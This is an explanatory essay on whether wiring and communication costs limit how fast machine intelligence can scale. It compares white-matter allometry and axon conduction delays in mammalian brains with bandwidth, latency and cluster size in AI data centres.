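# Do communication and wiring costs limit how fast machine intelligence can scale?

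## The question and the concepts it needs

Brains and computing clusters both consist of many simple processing units, and both depend on connections that take up space, use energy and add delay. As either system grows, signals have more places to go and farther to travel. In larger primate brains, long-distance wiring takes up a larger share of the volume. Training artificial intelligence on more chips requires moving more data between them, and the chips may be idle while the data is in transit.

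These observations raise the question of whether the resources needed to move information grow faster than the capacity to compute. If they do, each increase in a machine's size brings a little less benefit than the one before, and at some size further growth stops being worthwhile.

The answer matters to a dispute about how quickly AI could improve. A *fast takeoff* is an advance from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level within days to about a year. People who expect one usually suppose that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, and that nothing physical will slow them much. Communication costs could slow a takeoff, but only if they limit machines of the size it requires, and do so within that period. A limit on giant training runs would not weaken the case for a fast takeoff if the gains came mostly from better algorithms running on existing chips.

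### The parts of a brain and of a cluster

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals and sends out its own. The outgoing signal travels down a thin fibre called an axon, which may end a fraction of a millimetre away or on the far side of the brain. It passes to the next neuron at a junction called a synapse. Many long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator that makes signals travel faster. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) describes the two kinds of tissue that these parts form. Grey matter contains cell bodies, synapses and short local wiring. White matter consists of the long axons that link distant regions, most of which have myelin in large brains. According to *Evolution of the human brain*, across monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter increases in proportion to total brain volume, while white matter increases faster.

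A cluster is built from accelerators, which are chips for AI arithmetic such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Each accelerator has memory beside it for the numbers in use, and moving data even the short distance between the memory and the arithmetic circuits takes time and energy. Beyond the chip, the distances increase in stages. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater data centres, gives typical figures for each stage. A rack, a cabinet drawing about 140 kilowatts, holds up to 72 GPUs, and the links inside it carry 1.8 terabytes per second between chips. Traffic leaving the rack goes through switches, which route each message towards its destination. Outside the rack, GPUs are connected at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second, an order of magnitude less than inside it. Two tiers of switches join hundreds of thousands of GPUs into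 one network, and dedicated optical fibre connects that network to sites in other states.

### Four costs of communication

Neuroscientists use the term *wiring cost* for all the disadvantages of a connection. Wen and Chklovskii list its volume, the energy to maintain and use it, the delay and weakening of the signal, and the mechanisms that guide it into place during development. When comparing brains with machines, it helps to separate four costs: space or money, energy per bit, bandwidth and latency. Arguments about scaling often combine these, although they grow at different rates and have different remedies.

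Space is scarce in a skull, and extra wiring pushes neurons apart, which lengthens the existing wires. A company can put up another building, so the main cost of wiring a cluster is the money spent on cables and switches. Extra wiring still lengthens other connections in a cluster to some extent. Microsoft gave its Fairwater buildings two storeys so that racks could sit closer together, with shorter cables between them.

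Energy per bit is the energy needed to move a single 0 or 1 from one place to another, and it generally rises with distance. Published figures for clusters seldom report it separately. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 chip uses 700 watts itself but needs 1,700 watts of peak supply once its share of everything else is included. The extra 1,000 watts cover the network between chips, but also ordinary processors, cooling and losses in power distribution. The 700 watts include the power used to move data within the chip.

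Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the time before a message arrives, however small the message. Together they give the time for a transfer:

transfer time = latency + (size of message ÷ bandwidth)

A one-kilobyte message takes 10 nanoseconds to transmit on an 800-gigabit link, but 5 microseconds, or 500 times as long, to cross a kilometre of fibre. More bandwidth would therefore barely reduce the total time. A message of many terabytes takes far longer to transmit than to cross the fibre, so its total time depends almost entirely on bandwidth.

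Links can run in parallel, so a network's builders can buy more bandwidth by adding more of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates the cost of a hypothetical 4,800-kilometre network connecting 23 data centres for a single training run. One channel of light carries 800 gigabits per second, a pair of fibres carries 64 channels, and about 120 pairs carry 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, compared with $6,700 for the fibre and its casing. With switches, the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. At the same prices, doubling the bandwidth would add roughly $150 million. These estimates leave out the difficulty of getting permits across many states, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor for bandwidth to become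 the main expense.

Buying more bandwidth does not remove latency. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which takes 3.3 microseconds per kilometre in a vacuum and about 5 in glass. Data therefore crosses glass fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, although Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data on the company's fibre as moving at nearly the speed of light. Even a perfect replacement for glass could cut travel time by only about a third. In Epoch AI's example, a signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres between the sites, and one full exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Doubling the bandwidth would shorten the exchange to about 120 milliseconds, but even unlimited bandwidth could not bring it below 24.

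Engineering can reduce part of latency. Epoch AI allows about 28 microseconds for the switches at each site to convert a long-distance signal from light to electricity and back, which is as long as light takes to travel through 5.6 kilometres of fibre. A hop to the servers within a site adds less than a microsecond, equivalent to under 200 metres of fibre. Over such short distances, the length of the cable adds about as much latency as the equipment does, which helps explain why Microsoft describes the speed of light as "a key bottleneck" even inside a data centre.

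Brains are different because axons conduct signals far more slowly than any physical limit requires. By Wen and Chklovskii's figures, a myelinated axon one micrometre thick carries signals at very roughly 5 metres per second, and the speed rises in proportion to the thickness. Brains can therefore evolve lower latency through thicker axons, whereas thicker glass fibre does not make light travel faster. But doubling an axon's speed requires doubling its diameter, which quadruples its volume for the same length.

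### Allometric exponents

Biologists often use a power law, y = a·x^b, to describe how one quantity grows with another. The exponent b is called the *allometric exponent*. If b is 1, the two quantities grow in proportion. If b is 1.23, a tenfold increase in x multiplies y by about 17. The burden per unit, y/x, is usually what matters, and it grows only as x^0.23. It rises 1.7-fold for each tenfold increase in x, and nearly fivefold over a thousandfold increase. Whether a fivefold rise is crippling or trivial depends on the initial burden, which can't be determined from the exponent alone.

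Interpreting an exponent also requires a baseline. When a solid body grows without changing shape, its surface area increases as its volume to the power of two-thirds, so the baseline exponent for surfaces is 0.67. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compares brain scans of 14 primate species, from the galago, a small nocturnal primate with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres, to humans, with 905. Enlarging a galago cerebrum about 350-fold to human size, without changing its shape, would multiply the surface of the cortex by about 50. The measured surface increases about 140-fold, from 11 to 1,555 square centimetres, and the fitted exponent is 0.85. The surface of the cortex therefore grows faster than geometry alone would predict, even though the exponent is below 1.

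A power law is a straight line with slope b on a chart with logarithmic scales. The line is easy to extend past the last data point, but the fit doesn't show that the same mechanism still operates there. This applies to both clusters and brains.

### Why chips must exchange results

An AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them by repeating one step many times. The cluster runs a batch of text through the model, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It measures the error in the model's predictions and works out which small change to each parameter would reduce that error. It then uses these changes, called gradients, to update the parameters and starts on the next batch. Epoch AI gives a maximum batch size of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. One chip would take far too long to process a batch that large,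 so many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a slice of the batch. Each slice produces different gradients, so the copies stay identical only if they all apply the same total. The chips compute this total with an *all-reduce*, an operation in which every chip contributes numbers and receives their sum.

The largest models also require several chips to work on a single calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, explain that when chips split one matrix multiplication, each may have only a partial sum for every entry of the result. The chips have to combine those partial sums before the next calculation can start. They therefore exchange data at each layer within a step, as well as at the end of the step.

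Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations such as additions or multiplications. They judge a cluster by its *utilization*, the share of its peak arithmetic rate that does useful work. Utilization falls when chips wait for data. Larger batches reduce the number of times chips must exchange data, but only up to the *critical batch size*, beyond which extra tokens per update give sharply diminishing returns. Training therefore requires a minimum number of sequential steps, each with a minimum delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this leads to a *latency wall*, a limit on the size of a training run that can be completed in a fixed time, however many chips are added.

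### How large the clusters are

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (November 2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns it. Sites use different chips, so analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's capacity at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, its power for computing hardware at 946 megawatts and its capital cost at $35.8 billion. The site has fewer physical chips than H100-equivalents, because each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. SpaceXAI installed the chips in batches of 110,000, 110,000 and 220,000.

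The order changes when data centers are ranked by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) places Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, first at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 second, and OpenAI's Abilene site third at 824 megawatts. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

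A data centre of this size may not work as a single computer. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they stand near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network joins them. One site can also run many jobs at once, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Company totals are an even less reliable guide to the size of a single machine, because they cover a whole fleet. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that SpaceXAI's fleet was heading for 1.44 million GPUs. About a million H100-equivalents is best read as a single-site upper estimate of the largest machine that could work on one training run at the end of 2026.

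In mid-2024 the leading sites had only 100,000. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. A year is the longest period that still counts as a fast takeoff. If a cluster's wiring grew in proportion to its computing power raised to the power 1.23, an exponent that is so far only an illustration, a year of such growth would raise the wiring needed per unit of computing by about a third.

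## Why white matter grows faster than grey matter

The exponent 1.23 comes from measurements of mammalian brains. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compiled volumes for the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of grey matter that covers the brain, and for the white matter beneath it. Their 59 species range from the pygmy shrew to the elephant, and the volumes span five to six orders of magnitude. On logarithmic scales the species lie close to a straight line with a slope of 1.23 ± 0.01:

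white-matter volume ∝ (grey-matter volume)^1.23

The white-to-grey ratio therefore rises about 1.7 times with each tenfold increase in grey matter, and doubling it takes about twenty times as much grey matter. A mouse has 112 cubic millimetres of grey matter and 13 of white, a ratio of 0.12. A sea lion has about a thousand times as much grey matter and a ratio of 0.50. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) reports that white matter makes up 44% of cortical volume in humans, a ratio of 0.79. The line implies a 14-fold rise in the ratio across five orders of magnitude in grey matter, roughly the range from the smallest brains to the largest.

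Laughlin and Sejnowski give the correlation as 0.998. Even a fairly loose relationship produces a high correlation over such a wide range, so the scatter is more informative. The median species has 13% more or less white matter than the line predicts. The ±0.01 on the slope probably understates the uncertainty. Most of the points are based on one animal each, and 26 of the species are primates while only four are rodents. Related species also inherit similar brains, so the 59 species are not independent tests.

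The ratio of white to grey matter compares long wiring with short wiring, rather than wiring with computation, because grey matter is also mostly wiring. Axons and dendrites (the branching fibres through which neurons receive signals) fill about 60% of it. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds 4 kilometres of axon.

### Deriving the exponent

Zhang and Sejnowski explain the slope with two assumptions about geometry. The first is that every square millimetre of cortex sends and receives the same total cross-section of long-distance fibre, whether the animal is a shrew or an elephant. The second is that brains pack these fibres compactly, so their average length grows only as the cube root of grey-matter volume, in proportion to the brain's diameter.

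The volume of a bundle of fibres is its cross-section times its length. Total cross-section grows with the surface area of the cortex, S, and length grows with the cube root of grey-matter volume, G. White-matter volume, W, is then:

W ∝ S × G^(1/3)

The cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, with thickness growing as G^0.10. Surface area is volume divided by thickness, so it grows as G^0.90. W grows as surface area × G^(1/3), so its exponent is 0.90 + 0.33 = 1.23. If the cortex were equally thick in every species, surface area would grow in proportion to G, and the exponent would be 1.33.

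A cortex with ten times as much grey matter, for example, has 7.9 times the surface and fibres 2.2 times as long, which makes 17 times as much white matter. White matter outgrows grey entirely because of the longer fibres. If fibres were the same length in every species, white matter would grow a little more slowly than grey.

The match with the data is less impressive than the two decimal places make it look, because the correction for thickness was measured rather than derived from the theory. The theory alone predicts an exponent of 4/3. Zhang and Sejnowski tested that prediction separately, using surface areas and thicknesses from 27 species, and found a best fit of 1.36 ± 0.06. They also tested the assumption about length and found that grey-matter volume grew as the 3.3rd power of fibre length, where the theory predicts the third power. However, they inferred the lengths from other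 brain dimensions rather than tracing fibres.

Even a perfect match would not establish the cause. The blog post *paper a day* (2006) notes that the data are consistent with minimal wiring but do not show that brains evolved to minimise it. Other derivations give similar exponents, including one from Rent's rule, a power law for how many connections leave a block of a network. Also, if white matter volume is an exact power of grey matter volume, neither can be an exact power of their sum, so the proportional growth of grey matter with total brain volume described in *Evolution of the human brain* can only be approximate.

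### Why every neuron cannot connect to every other

With a fixed cross-section of fibre per square millimetre, a brain cannot connect every neuron to every other. Connecting n neurons this way would take n × (n − 1) one-way links, or roughly n², so ten times as many neurons would need about a hundred times as many links. The links would also get longer, because they take up space and push the neurons apart.

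*Brain Size and Number of Neurons* (Braitenberg, 2001) calculates the volume a brain would need if every neuron were connected to every other, assuming fibres with a cross-section of one square micrometre and an average length of half the brain's diameter. With n neurons, the number of fibres grows as n², and their average length grows with the diameter, which is proportional to the cube root of the volume, V. So V ∝ n² × V^(1/3), which simplifies to V ∝ n³. A thousand neurons would fit into 0.35 cubic millimetres, but the 10 million that Braitenberg assigns to a mouse would need 350 cubic metres, and the 10 billion of a human brain would need 350 cubic kilometres.

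In real brains, the number of connections per neuron stays roughly constant, or at least grows far more slowly than the number of neurons, so the fraction of possible connections that exist falls as brains get larger. A typical cortical neuron receives on the order of 10,000 synapses. If each came from a different neuron, it would receive input from one in a thousand neurons in a brain of 10 million, and from one in a million in a brain of 10 billion. Connections are also concentrated among nearby neurons. Laughlin and Sejnowski put the chance of a direct link at about one in a hundred for two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex, and one in a million for two that are far apart. In macaques, Markov and colleagues (2013) found that only about 20% of cortical connections run between different cortical areas, and about 5% reach beyond neighbouring areas.

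A brain can connect each of its parts to every other part without connecting every pair of neurons. Braitenberg imagines dividing 10 billion neurons into 100,000 compartments of 100,000 neurons each. Each neuron in a compartment sends one long fibre to a different compartment, so every compartment connects directly to all the others. This takes 10 billion fibres, instead of the 100 billion billion needed to link every neuron to every other, and by his formula they occupy about 350 cubic centimetres. Rough estimates of real white matter in mice, monkeys and humans were compatible with the scheme, although real fibres run in bundles between particular places rather than spreading evenly over the cortex.

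Brain scans suggest that connections between whole regions also become sparser in larger brains. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, Ardesch and colleagues divided each cerebral hemisphere into 50 regions in every species and counted the pairs of regions that fibre tracts joined. The share of pairs joined fell from 52% in the galago to between 31% and 37% in great apes, including humans. The connections were also shorter relative to brain size. Those spanning less than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of the total in the galago and 60% in humans.

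The evidence for sparser links between brain regions is weaker than the evidence for sparser links between neurons. The scans track the diffusion of water along fibres, a method that misses some tracts and produces others that don't exist. Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) also note in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* that an earlier analysis of the much wider set of scans they used found overall connectivity to be constant across mammals. Links between individual neurons, by contrast, must become sparser as the number of neurons grows, unless the number of connections per neuron grows just as fast.

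### How much the exponent varies

Later measurements also show that white matter outgrows grey matter in most mammals, with exponents from 1.10 to 1.28. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) reports the highest value, for the neocortex, which is the largest part of the cerebral cortex in most mammals. Puxeddu and colleagues obtained 1.16 from scans of 201 animals. Their fitted line gives a whole-brain ratio of white to grey matter of about 0.07 for the smallest animal and 0.34 for the largest.

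Primates on their own tend to give lower values, as in *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*, which covers monkeys and apes. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, fitted rodents and primates separately. Small differences between exponents have large consequences for how quickly the ratio doubles:

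| Source | Species | Exponent | Rise in ratio with 10 times the grey matter | Grey matter needed to double the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Allman | 45 mammals | 1.28 | 1.9-fold | 12-fold |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | 5 rodents | 1.25 | 1.8-fold | 16-fold |
| Zhang and Sejnowski | 59 mammals | 1.23 | 1.7-fold | 20-fold |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues | primates and a tree shrew | 1.18 | 1.5-fold | 43-fold |
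| *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* | 18 monkeys and apes | 1.18 | 1.5-fold | 47-fold |
| Puxeddu and colleagues | 103 mammals | 1.16 | 1.4-fold | 76-fold |
| *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* | 14 primates | 1.10 | 1.3-fold | 1,000-fold |

The 95% confidence interval for the lowest estimate runs from 0.99 to 1.21, so data from those 14 species alone could not rule out proportional growth. But white matter's share of their cerebrum rises with size, from 37% in the galago to 48% in humans.

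Bush and Allman also measured the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, and found an exponent of 1.13. In a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Bush explains that this comparison helps separate two possible reasons why larger brains have more white matter. Each neuron might make more long connections, or the axons might be thicker. The white matter of the cerebellum contains no fibres running between areas of its own cortex, so extra connections of that kind cannot make it grow faster than the grey matter. An exponent above 1 therefore suggests that thicker or longer axons contribute. Connections between areas may also contribute in the neocortex, where the exponent is larger.

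### Rodents and primates

Ventura-Antunes and colleagues counted cells as well as measuring volumes. When they plotted white-matter volume against grey-matter volume, rodents and primates had similar slopes, with exponents of 1.250 and 1.184 and overlapping confidence intervals, but the two groups lay on separate lines. A bonnet macaque has less grey matter per hemisphere than a capybara, the largest rodent (13.2 cubic centimetres against 16.9), but nearly twice as much white matter. If primates have more white matter for a given amount of grey matter and also tend to have larger brains, a single line fitted to all mammals could be steeper than the lines for some of the groups.

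Rodents and primates differ more when size is measured by the number of cortical neurons instead of grey-matter volume. White matter grows as the number of neurons to the power 2.009 in rodents but only 1.080 in primates. A rodent cortex with ten times as many neurons has about 100 times as much white matter, or ten times as much per neuron. A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons has about 12 times as much, or only 1.2 times as much per neuron.

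A baboon has about 1.4 billion cortical neurons and 18 cubic centimetres of white matter per hemisphere. Under the rodent rule, a hypothetical rodent with that many neurons would need around 440 cubic centimetres per hemisphere. This figure extrapolates the rule to nine times as many neurons as a capybara has, so it is useful only as a rough estimate.

Ventura-Antunes and colleagues trace the difference to the fraction of cortical neurons with axons in the white matter and the thickness of those axons. In rodents, the fraction stays constant as the brain gains neurons, but the axons get thicker, with their average cross-section about doubling for every tenfold increase in neurons. In primates, the average thickness stays the same, but the fraction falls by about 30% for every tenfold increase in neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, which partly makes up for the longer distances in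 a large rodent brain.

These explanations are less certain than the volume measurements. The sample had only five rodents and no humans, and the researchers inferred the length of the axons from the number of non-neuronal cells in the white matter. The estimated fall in the connected fraction is also imprecise, with an exponent of −0.159 ± 0.137. But the contrast in white matter per neuron doesn't depend on any of those inferences. It is directly relevant to machines because it means that two designs built from similar parts can need very different amounts of wiring as they grow.

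### White matter as a result of folding

Mota and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, reject the universal law altogether. After comparing several groups of mammals, they conclude that white matter does not follow grey matter in the same way in all of them, and that its volume does not reflect a minimisation of wiring. They propose that both volumes follow from how the cortex folds:

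grey-matter volume ÷ √(cortical thickness) = a function of total cortical volume

Total volume here means grey and white matter together, and the same formula applies to all the mammals studied. It gives the volume of grey matter from total cortical volume and thickness, without using the number of neurons, and white matter is the remainder. At a given total volume, a cortex that is 21% thicker has 10% more grey matter and correspondingly less white matter.

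How much white matter outgrows grey matter varies between groups of mammals because their cortices thicken at different rates. The exponents in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* imply that a tenfold increase in cortical surface makes the cortex 2.9 times as thick in even-toed hoofed mammals such as deer, 2.2 times in rodents and 1.5 times in primates. Rapid thickening adds grey matter and keeps its share up. This fits the observation in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* that white matter does not outgrow grey matter in these hoofed mammals.

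Rodents seem to be a problem for this account, because their cortex thickens faster than that of primates, yet their white matter outgrows grey at least as steeply as in primates. This is partly because white matter starts as a very small share of cortical volume. From mouse to capybara, that share nearly triples, from 8% to 23%, while the grey share falls by about a sixth, from 92% to 77%.

The exponent's relevance to clusters depends on which explanation is right. On Zhang and Sejnowski's account, white matter grows because communication between distant areas needs more fibre, so the exponent measures a wiring requirement that machines might share. If the mechanics of folding fix white matter volume, the exponent partly reflects how a sheet of tissue behaves as it grows, and a data centre has nothing equivalent. The two explanations are not entirely separate, however. Ventura-Antunes and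 colleagues suggest that tension in the axons pulls the cortex into folds. If so, the wiring would help determine the cortex's shape, which in turn determines white matter volume.

### White matter and the surface of the cortex

*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* concludes that white matter does not keep pace with the surface area of the cortex in larger primates. The white-to-grey ratio can still rise, because it compares white matter with the volume of grey matter rather than with cortical surface area.

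From galago to human, the surface area of the cortex increases about 140-fold and the volume of white matter about 450-fold, so a human has about 3.2 times as much white matter per square centimetre of cortex. But a human cerebrum is also about seven times as wide. If fibres lengthen in proportion, each square centimetre of cortex would need seven times as much white matter to keep the same cross-section of fibre. With only 3.2 times as much, that cross-section would fall by slightly more than half.

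Folding brings some distant areas closer together, so the average fibre may lengthen less than this and the true fall may be smaller. The corpus callosum, the thick bundle that joins the two hemispheres, allows a check that assumes nothing about fibre length, because scans show its cross-section directly. One square centimetre of it serves 90 square centimetres of cortex in the galago, 132 in chimpanzees and 211 in humans, so from galago to human its cross-section relative to the cortex again falls by slightly more than half.

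The result contradicts the assumption that every square millimetre of cortex keeps the same cross-section of long-distance fibre as brains get larger, at least among primates. It also helps explain why the primate exponents are low. Larger primates devote more of their brains to white matter, yet each part of the cortex has less long-distance capacity than in a smaller primate. The white-to-grey ratio alone would understate how much harder it becomes to keep distant areas connected, because it doesn't count the connections that larger brains lack.

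### What the law implies about larger brains

None of these exponents sets a maximum size for a brain, though larger brains need more white matter for each unit of grey matter. If a cortex with twenty times the grey matter of a human's followed the 1.23 law, its white-to-grey ratio would double, from 0.79 to about 1.6, and white matter would fill 61% of the cortex instead of 44%. Each cubic centimetre of grey matter, counting its share of the white matter, would then take up about 2.6 cubic centimetres of cortex, 44% more than the 1.8 in humans.

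The law also compares species that natural selection has already shaped, each with its own cortical thickness, axon calibre and density of connections. The slope does not predict what would happen if one of those brains grew larger with its design unchanged, and the contrast between rodents and primates suggests that the design matters a great deal. If something does stop brains from growing, it has to be a constraint that volume alone does not capture, such as the energy a brain consumes or the time signals take to cross it.

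## Delay and energy in larger brains

The speed of an electrical pulse along an axon depends on the axon's thickness and on whether it is insulated with myelin. A bare axon regenerates the pulse all along its length, while a myelinated one regenerates it only at small gaps in the insulation, which is much faster. Wen and Chklovskii estimate that a bare axon one micrometre thick carries signals at about 1 metre per second, a fifth of the speed of a myelinated axon of the same thickness. Thickening a bare axon also increases its speed less than thickening a myelinated one, because a bare axon's speed rises only with the square root of its diameter. A bare axon would have to be 25 micrometres thick, with 625 times the cross-section, to match the one-micrometre myelinated axon.

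If a brain doubles in length, width and height, its long axons also double in length and must carry signals twice as fast to cross it in the same time. A myelinated axon needs twice the diameter to do this, which gives it four times the cross-sectional area and, at twice the length, eight times the volume. A bare axon needs four times the diameter, which gives it 32 times the volume.

The brain itself also has eight times the volume, so the same number of myelinated axons would fill the same share of it. But if the larger brain has eight times as many neurons, each with its own long axon, those axons need 64 times the volume.

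Wen and Chklovskii derive a minimum delay from this conflict. Let N neurons each send one axon of diameter D across a brain of length L, and ignore everything else in the brain. The axons take up a volume of about N × D² × L, which must fit into L³, so L is at least √N × D. The delay is L divided by the speed, B × D, where B is 5 metres per second per micrometre. The diameter cancels out:

minimum delay ≈ √N ÷ B

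Thicker axons conduct signals faster, but they enlarge the brain by the same factor, so thickening all of them gains nothing. The minimum delay is about 20 milliseconds for the 10 billion neurons that Wen and Chklovskii assign to the human cortex, and 0.6 milliseconds for the 10 million of a mouse. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. A brain can make some of its connections much faster by thickening only those. If 1% of the long axons in a human cortex had to be fast, their minimum delay would be about 2 milliseconds by the same formula.

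### A few fast axons

Wang and colleagues (2008) compared axons in mammals from shrews to whales, and *Evolution of the human brain* summarises their results. In small brains, white matter is mostly thin, unmyelinated axons, which are compact but slow and use a lot of energy per signal. Larger brains have a greater share of thick, myelinated axons, which are faster and use less energy per signal. Signals in the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds.

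Few axons are that fast. In *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*, Wang (2004) put the share of extremely fast axons at 0 to 5% and the slowest crossing times at around a second. But even a small share of thick axons can take up much of the white matter. If one axon in twenty had five times the diameter of the rest, these thick axons would fill 57% of the total axon cross-section.

Thicker axons only partly make up for the longer distances in larger brains. *The corpus callosum in primates* covers species whose brain mass varies 97-fold, so their brain length should vary about 4.6-fold. Estimated times for a signal to cross between the hemispheres range from 11 to 38 milliseconds (3.5-fold) for axons of median thickness, and from 3 to 9 milliseconds (threefold) for axons at the 95th percentile of thickness. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity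 in primates* reports that the axons linking the hemispheres are slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees, although human brains are about three times as large.

Delays also differ between parts of one brain. Caminiti, Carducci and colleagues (2013), in *Diameter, length, speed, and conduction delay of callosal axons in macaque monkeys*, calculated delays in the corpus callosum from axon diameters in tissue samples and tract lengths in scans of 13 people. They first checked the scanning method against tissue from monkeys. Delays were shortest for areas that control movement or process touch, and longest for temporal, parietal and visual areas. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, report that human delays range from a few milliseconds for thick motor fibres to more than 15 milliseconds for thin prefrontal ones.

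Electrical recordings give similar values for the human cortex as a whole. *A brain atlas of axonal and synaptic delays* used patients' responses to electrical stimulation and found a median axonal delay of 10.2 milliseconds between cortical regions in those over 15. Only 16% of the delays exceeded 20 milliseconds.

According to *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, signals take about as long to pass between the hemispheres in rats as in monkeys and humans, so evolution may have compensated for the longer distances in larger brains in at least some pathways. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that slow axons might have uses of their own, so long delays may not be merely "a necessary evil".

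### Why grey and white matter separate

Delays within a small patch of cortex matter too, because neighbouring neurons may exchange signals repeatedly during one computation. Wen and Chklovskii argue that brains separate grey matter from white because this keeps local delays short.

In a densely connected local network, every neuron's wiring passes close enough to every other's to form a synapse. Such a network can have about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, if the average delay must stay near one millisecond. A whole human cortex wired this way would have delays of several seconds. Brains therefore combine dense local networks with sparse long-distance axons.

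Running the long axons straight through the local networks would push neighbouring neurons apart and lengthen the local wires. Thickening those wires could not restore the original delay, because they are unmyelinated and conduct faster only in proportion to the square root of their diameter. Long myelinated axons can make up for a detour by getting thicker. It is therefore better for each long axon to leave the grey matter by the shortest route, travel through a tract of white matter, and re-enter the grey matter near its target.

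But too many tracts also lengthen local wiring. A neuron beside a tract has fewer neighbours on that side, so its connections must reach farther in other directions. Balancing the two effects gives an optimal size for a block of grey matter, which in the cortex corresponds to its thickness:

thickness ≈ n^(7/9) × d^(5/3) ÷ D^(2/3)

Here n is the number of neurons in a local network, d the diameter of local wires and D the diameter of long axons. With 10,000 neurons and both diameters equal to one micrometre, the formula gives 1.3 millimetres, which Wen and Chklovskii round to 1 millimetre.

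Werbos and Wack put the thickness of grey matter at 2 to 4 millimetres, so the prediction is too low by a factor of two or three. That is a fair result for a method that ignores numerical factors, but the test is not demanding, because doubling the assumed size of the local network would raise the predicted thickness 1.7-fold.

The change in cortical thickness with brain size is a better test. The theory implies that a thousandfold increase in brain volume should make the cortex 2.8 times as thick, and the measured relationship gives 2.2. The formula also does reasonably well outside the cortex. It predicts patches of 0.3 millimetres in the rodent neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain, which agrees with anatomy. It also predicts a core of about 8 millimetres in the spinal cord, which is the right order of magnitude.

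For small brains, where long axons take up little room, the theory predicts grey matter with tracts running through it, but a mouse has a smooth sheet of cortex with white matter underneath. Wen and Chklovskii acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that development or other functional requirements might account for it. Minimising delay is thus a plausible reason for separating grey and white matter in large brains, but it does not explain the layout of the mammalian cortex in general.

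### Specialised hemispheres

A large brain can also reduce delays by sending signals across itself less often. Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, proposed that the left and right hemispheres specialise for this reason. They estimated that an average myelinated fibre between the human temporal lobes has a delay of more than 25 milliseconds. One crossing might be tolerable, but four would take over 100 milliseconds. A brain could avoid this delay by keeping the circuits for each fast, detailed task in one hemisphere. The hypothesis predicts strong specialisation in elephants and whales.

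Some comparative evidence is consistent with this. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* describes a comparison of seven species, from rats to humans, in which the number of callosal fibres relative to cortical cells fell as brain mass rose. It also cites a study of 45 primates that linked anatomical asymmetry to the relative size of the callosum. But these findings are about the number of connections and don't show that delay matters. A thin callosum would favour specialisation even if signals crossed it instantly, because it could carry less information.

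*Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse et al., 2023) tested the hypothesis in 28 species, using preference for the left or right limb as a sign of specialisation. If the hypothesis were right, species with larger brains would have fewer animals with no preference, more that preferred the left limb, and more that preferred the right. The researchers made all three predictions for both brain mass and number of neurons.

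Only the two predictions about right-preferring animals held. Left preferences became rarer in larger-brained species, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and the share of animals without a preference showed no significant relationship with brain size. The two successful predictions hardly count as separate evidence, because brain mass and neuron number had a correlation of 0.989. The delay hypothesis also makes no prediction about direction, so it would not predict a shift from left to right. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social species may benefit when most individuals favour the same side.

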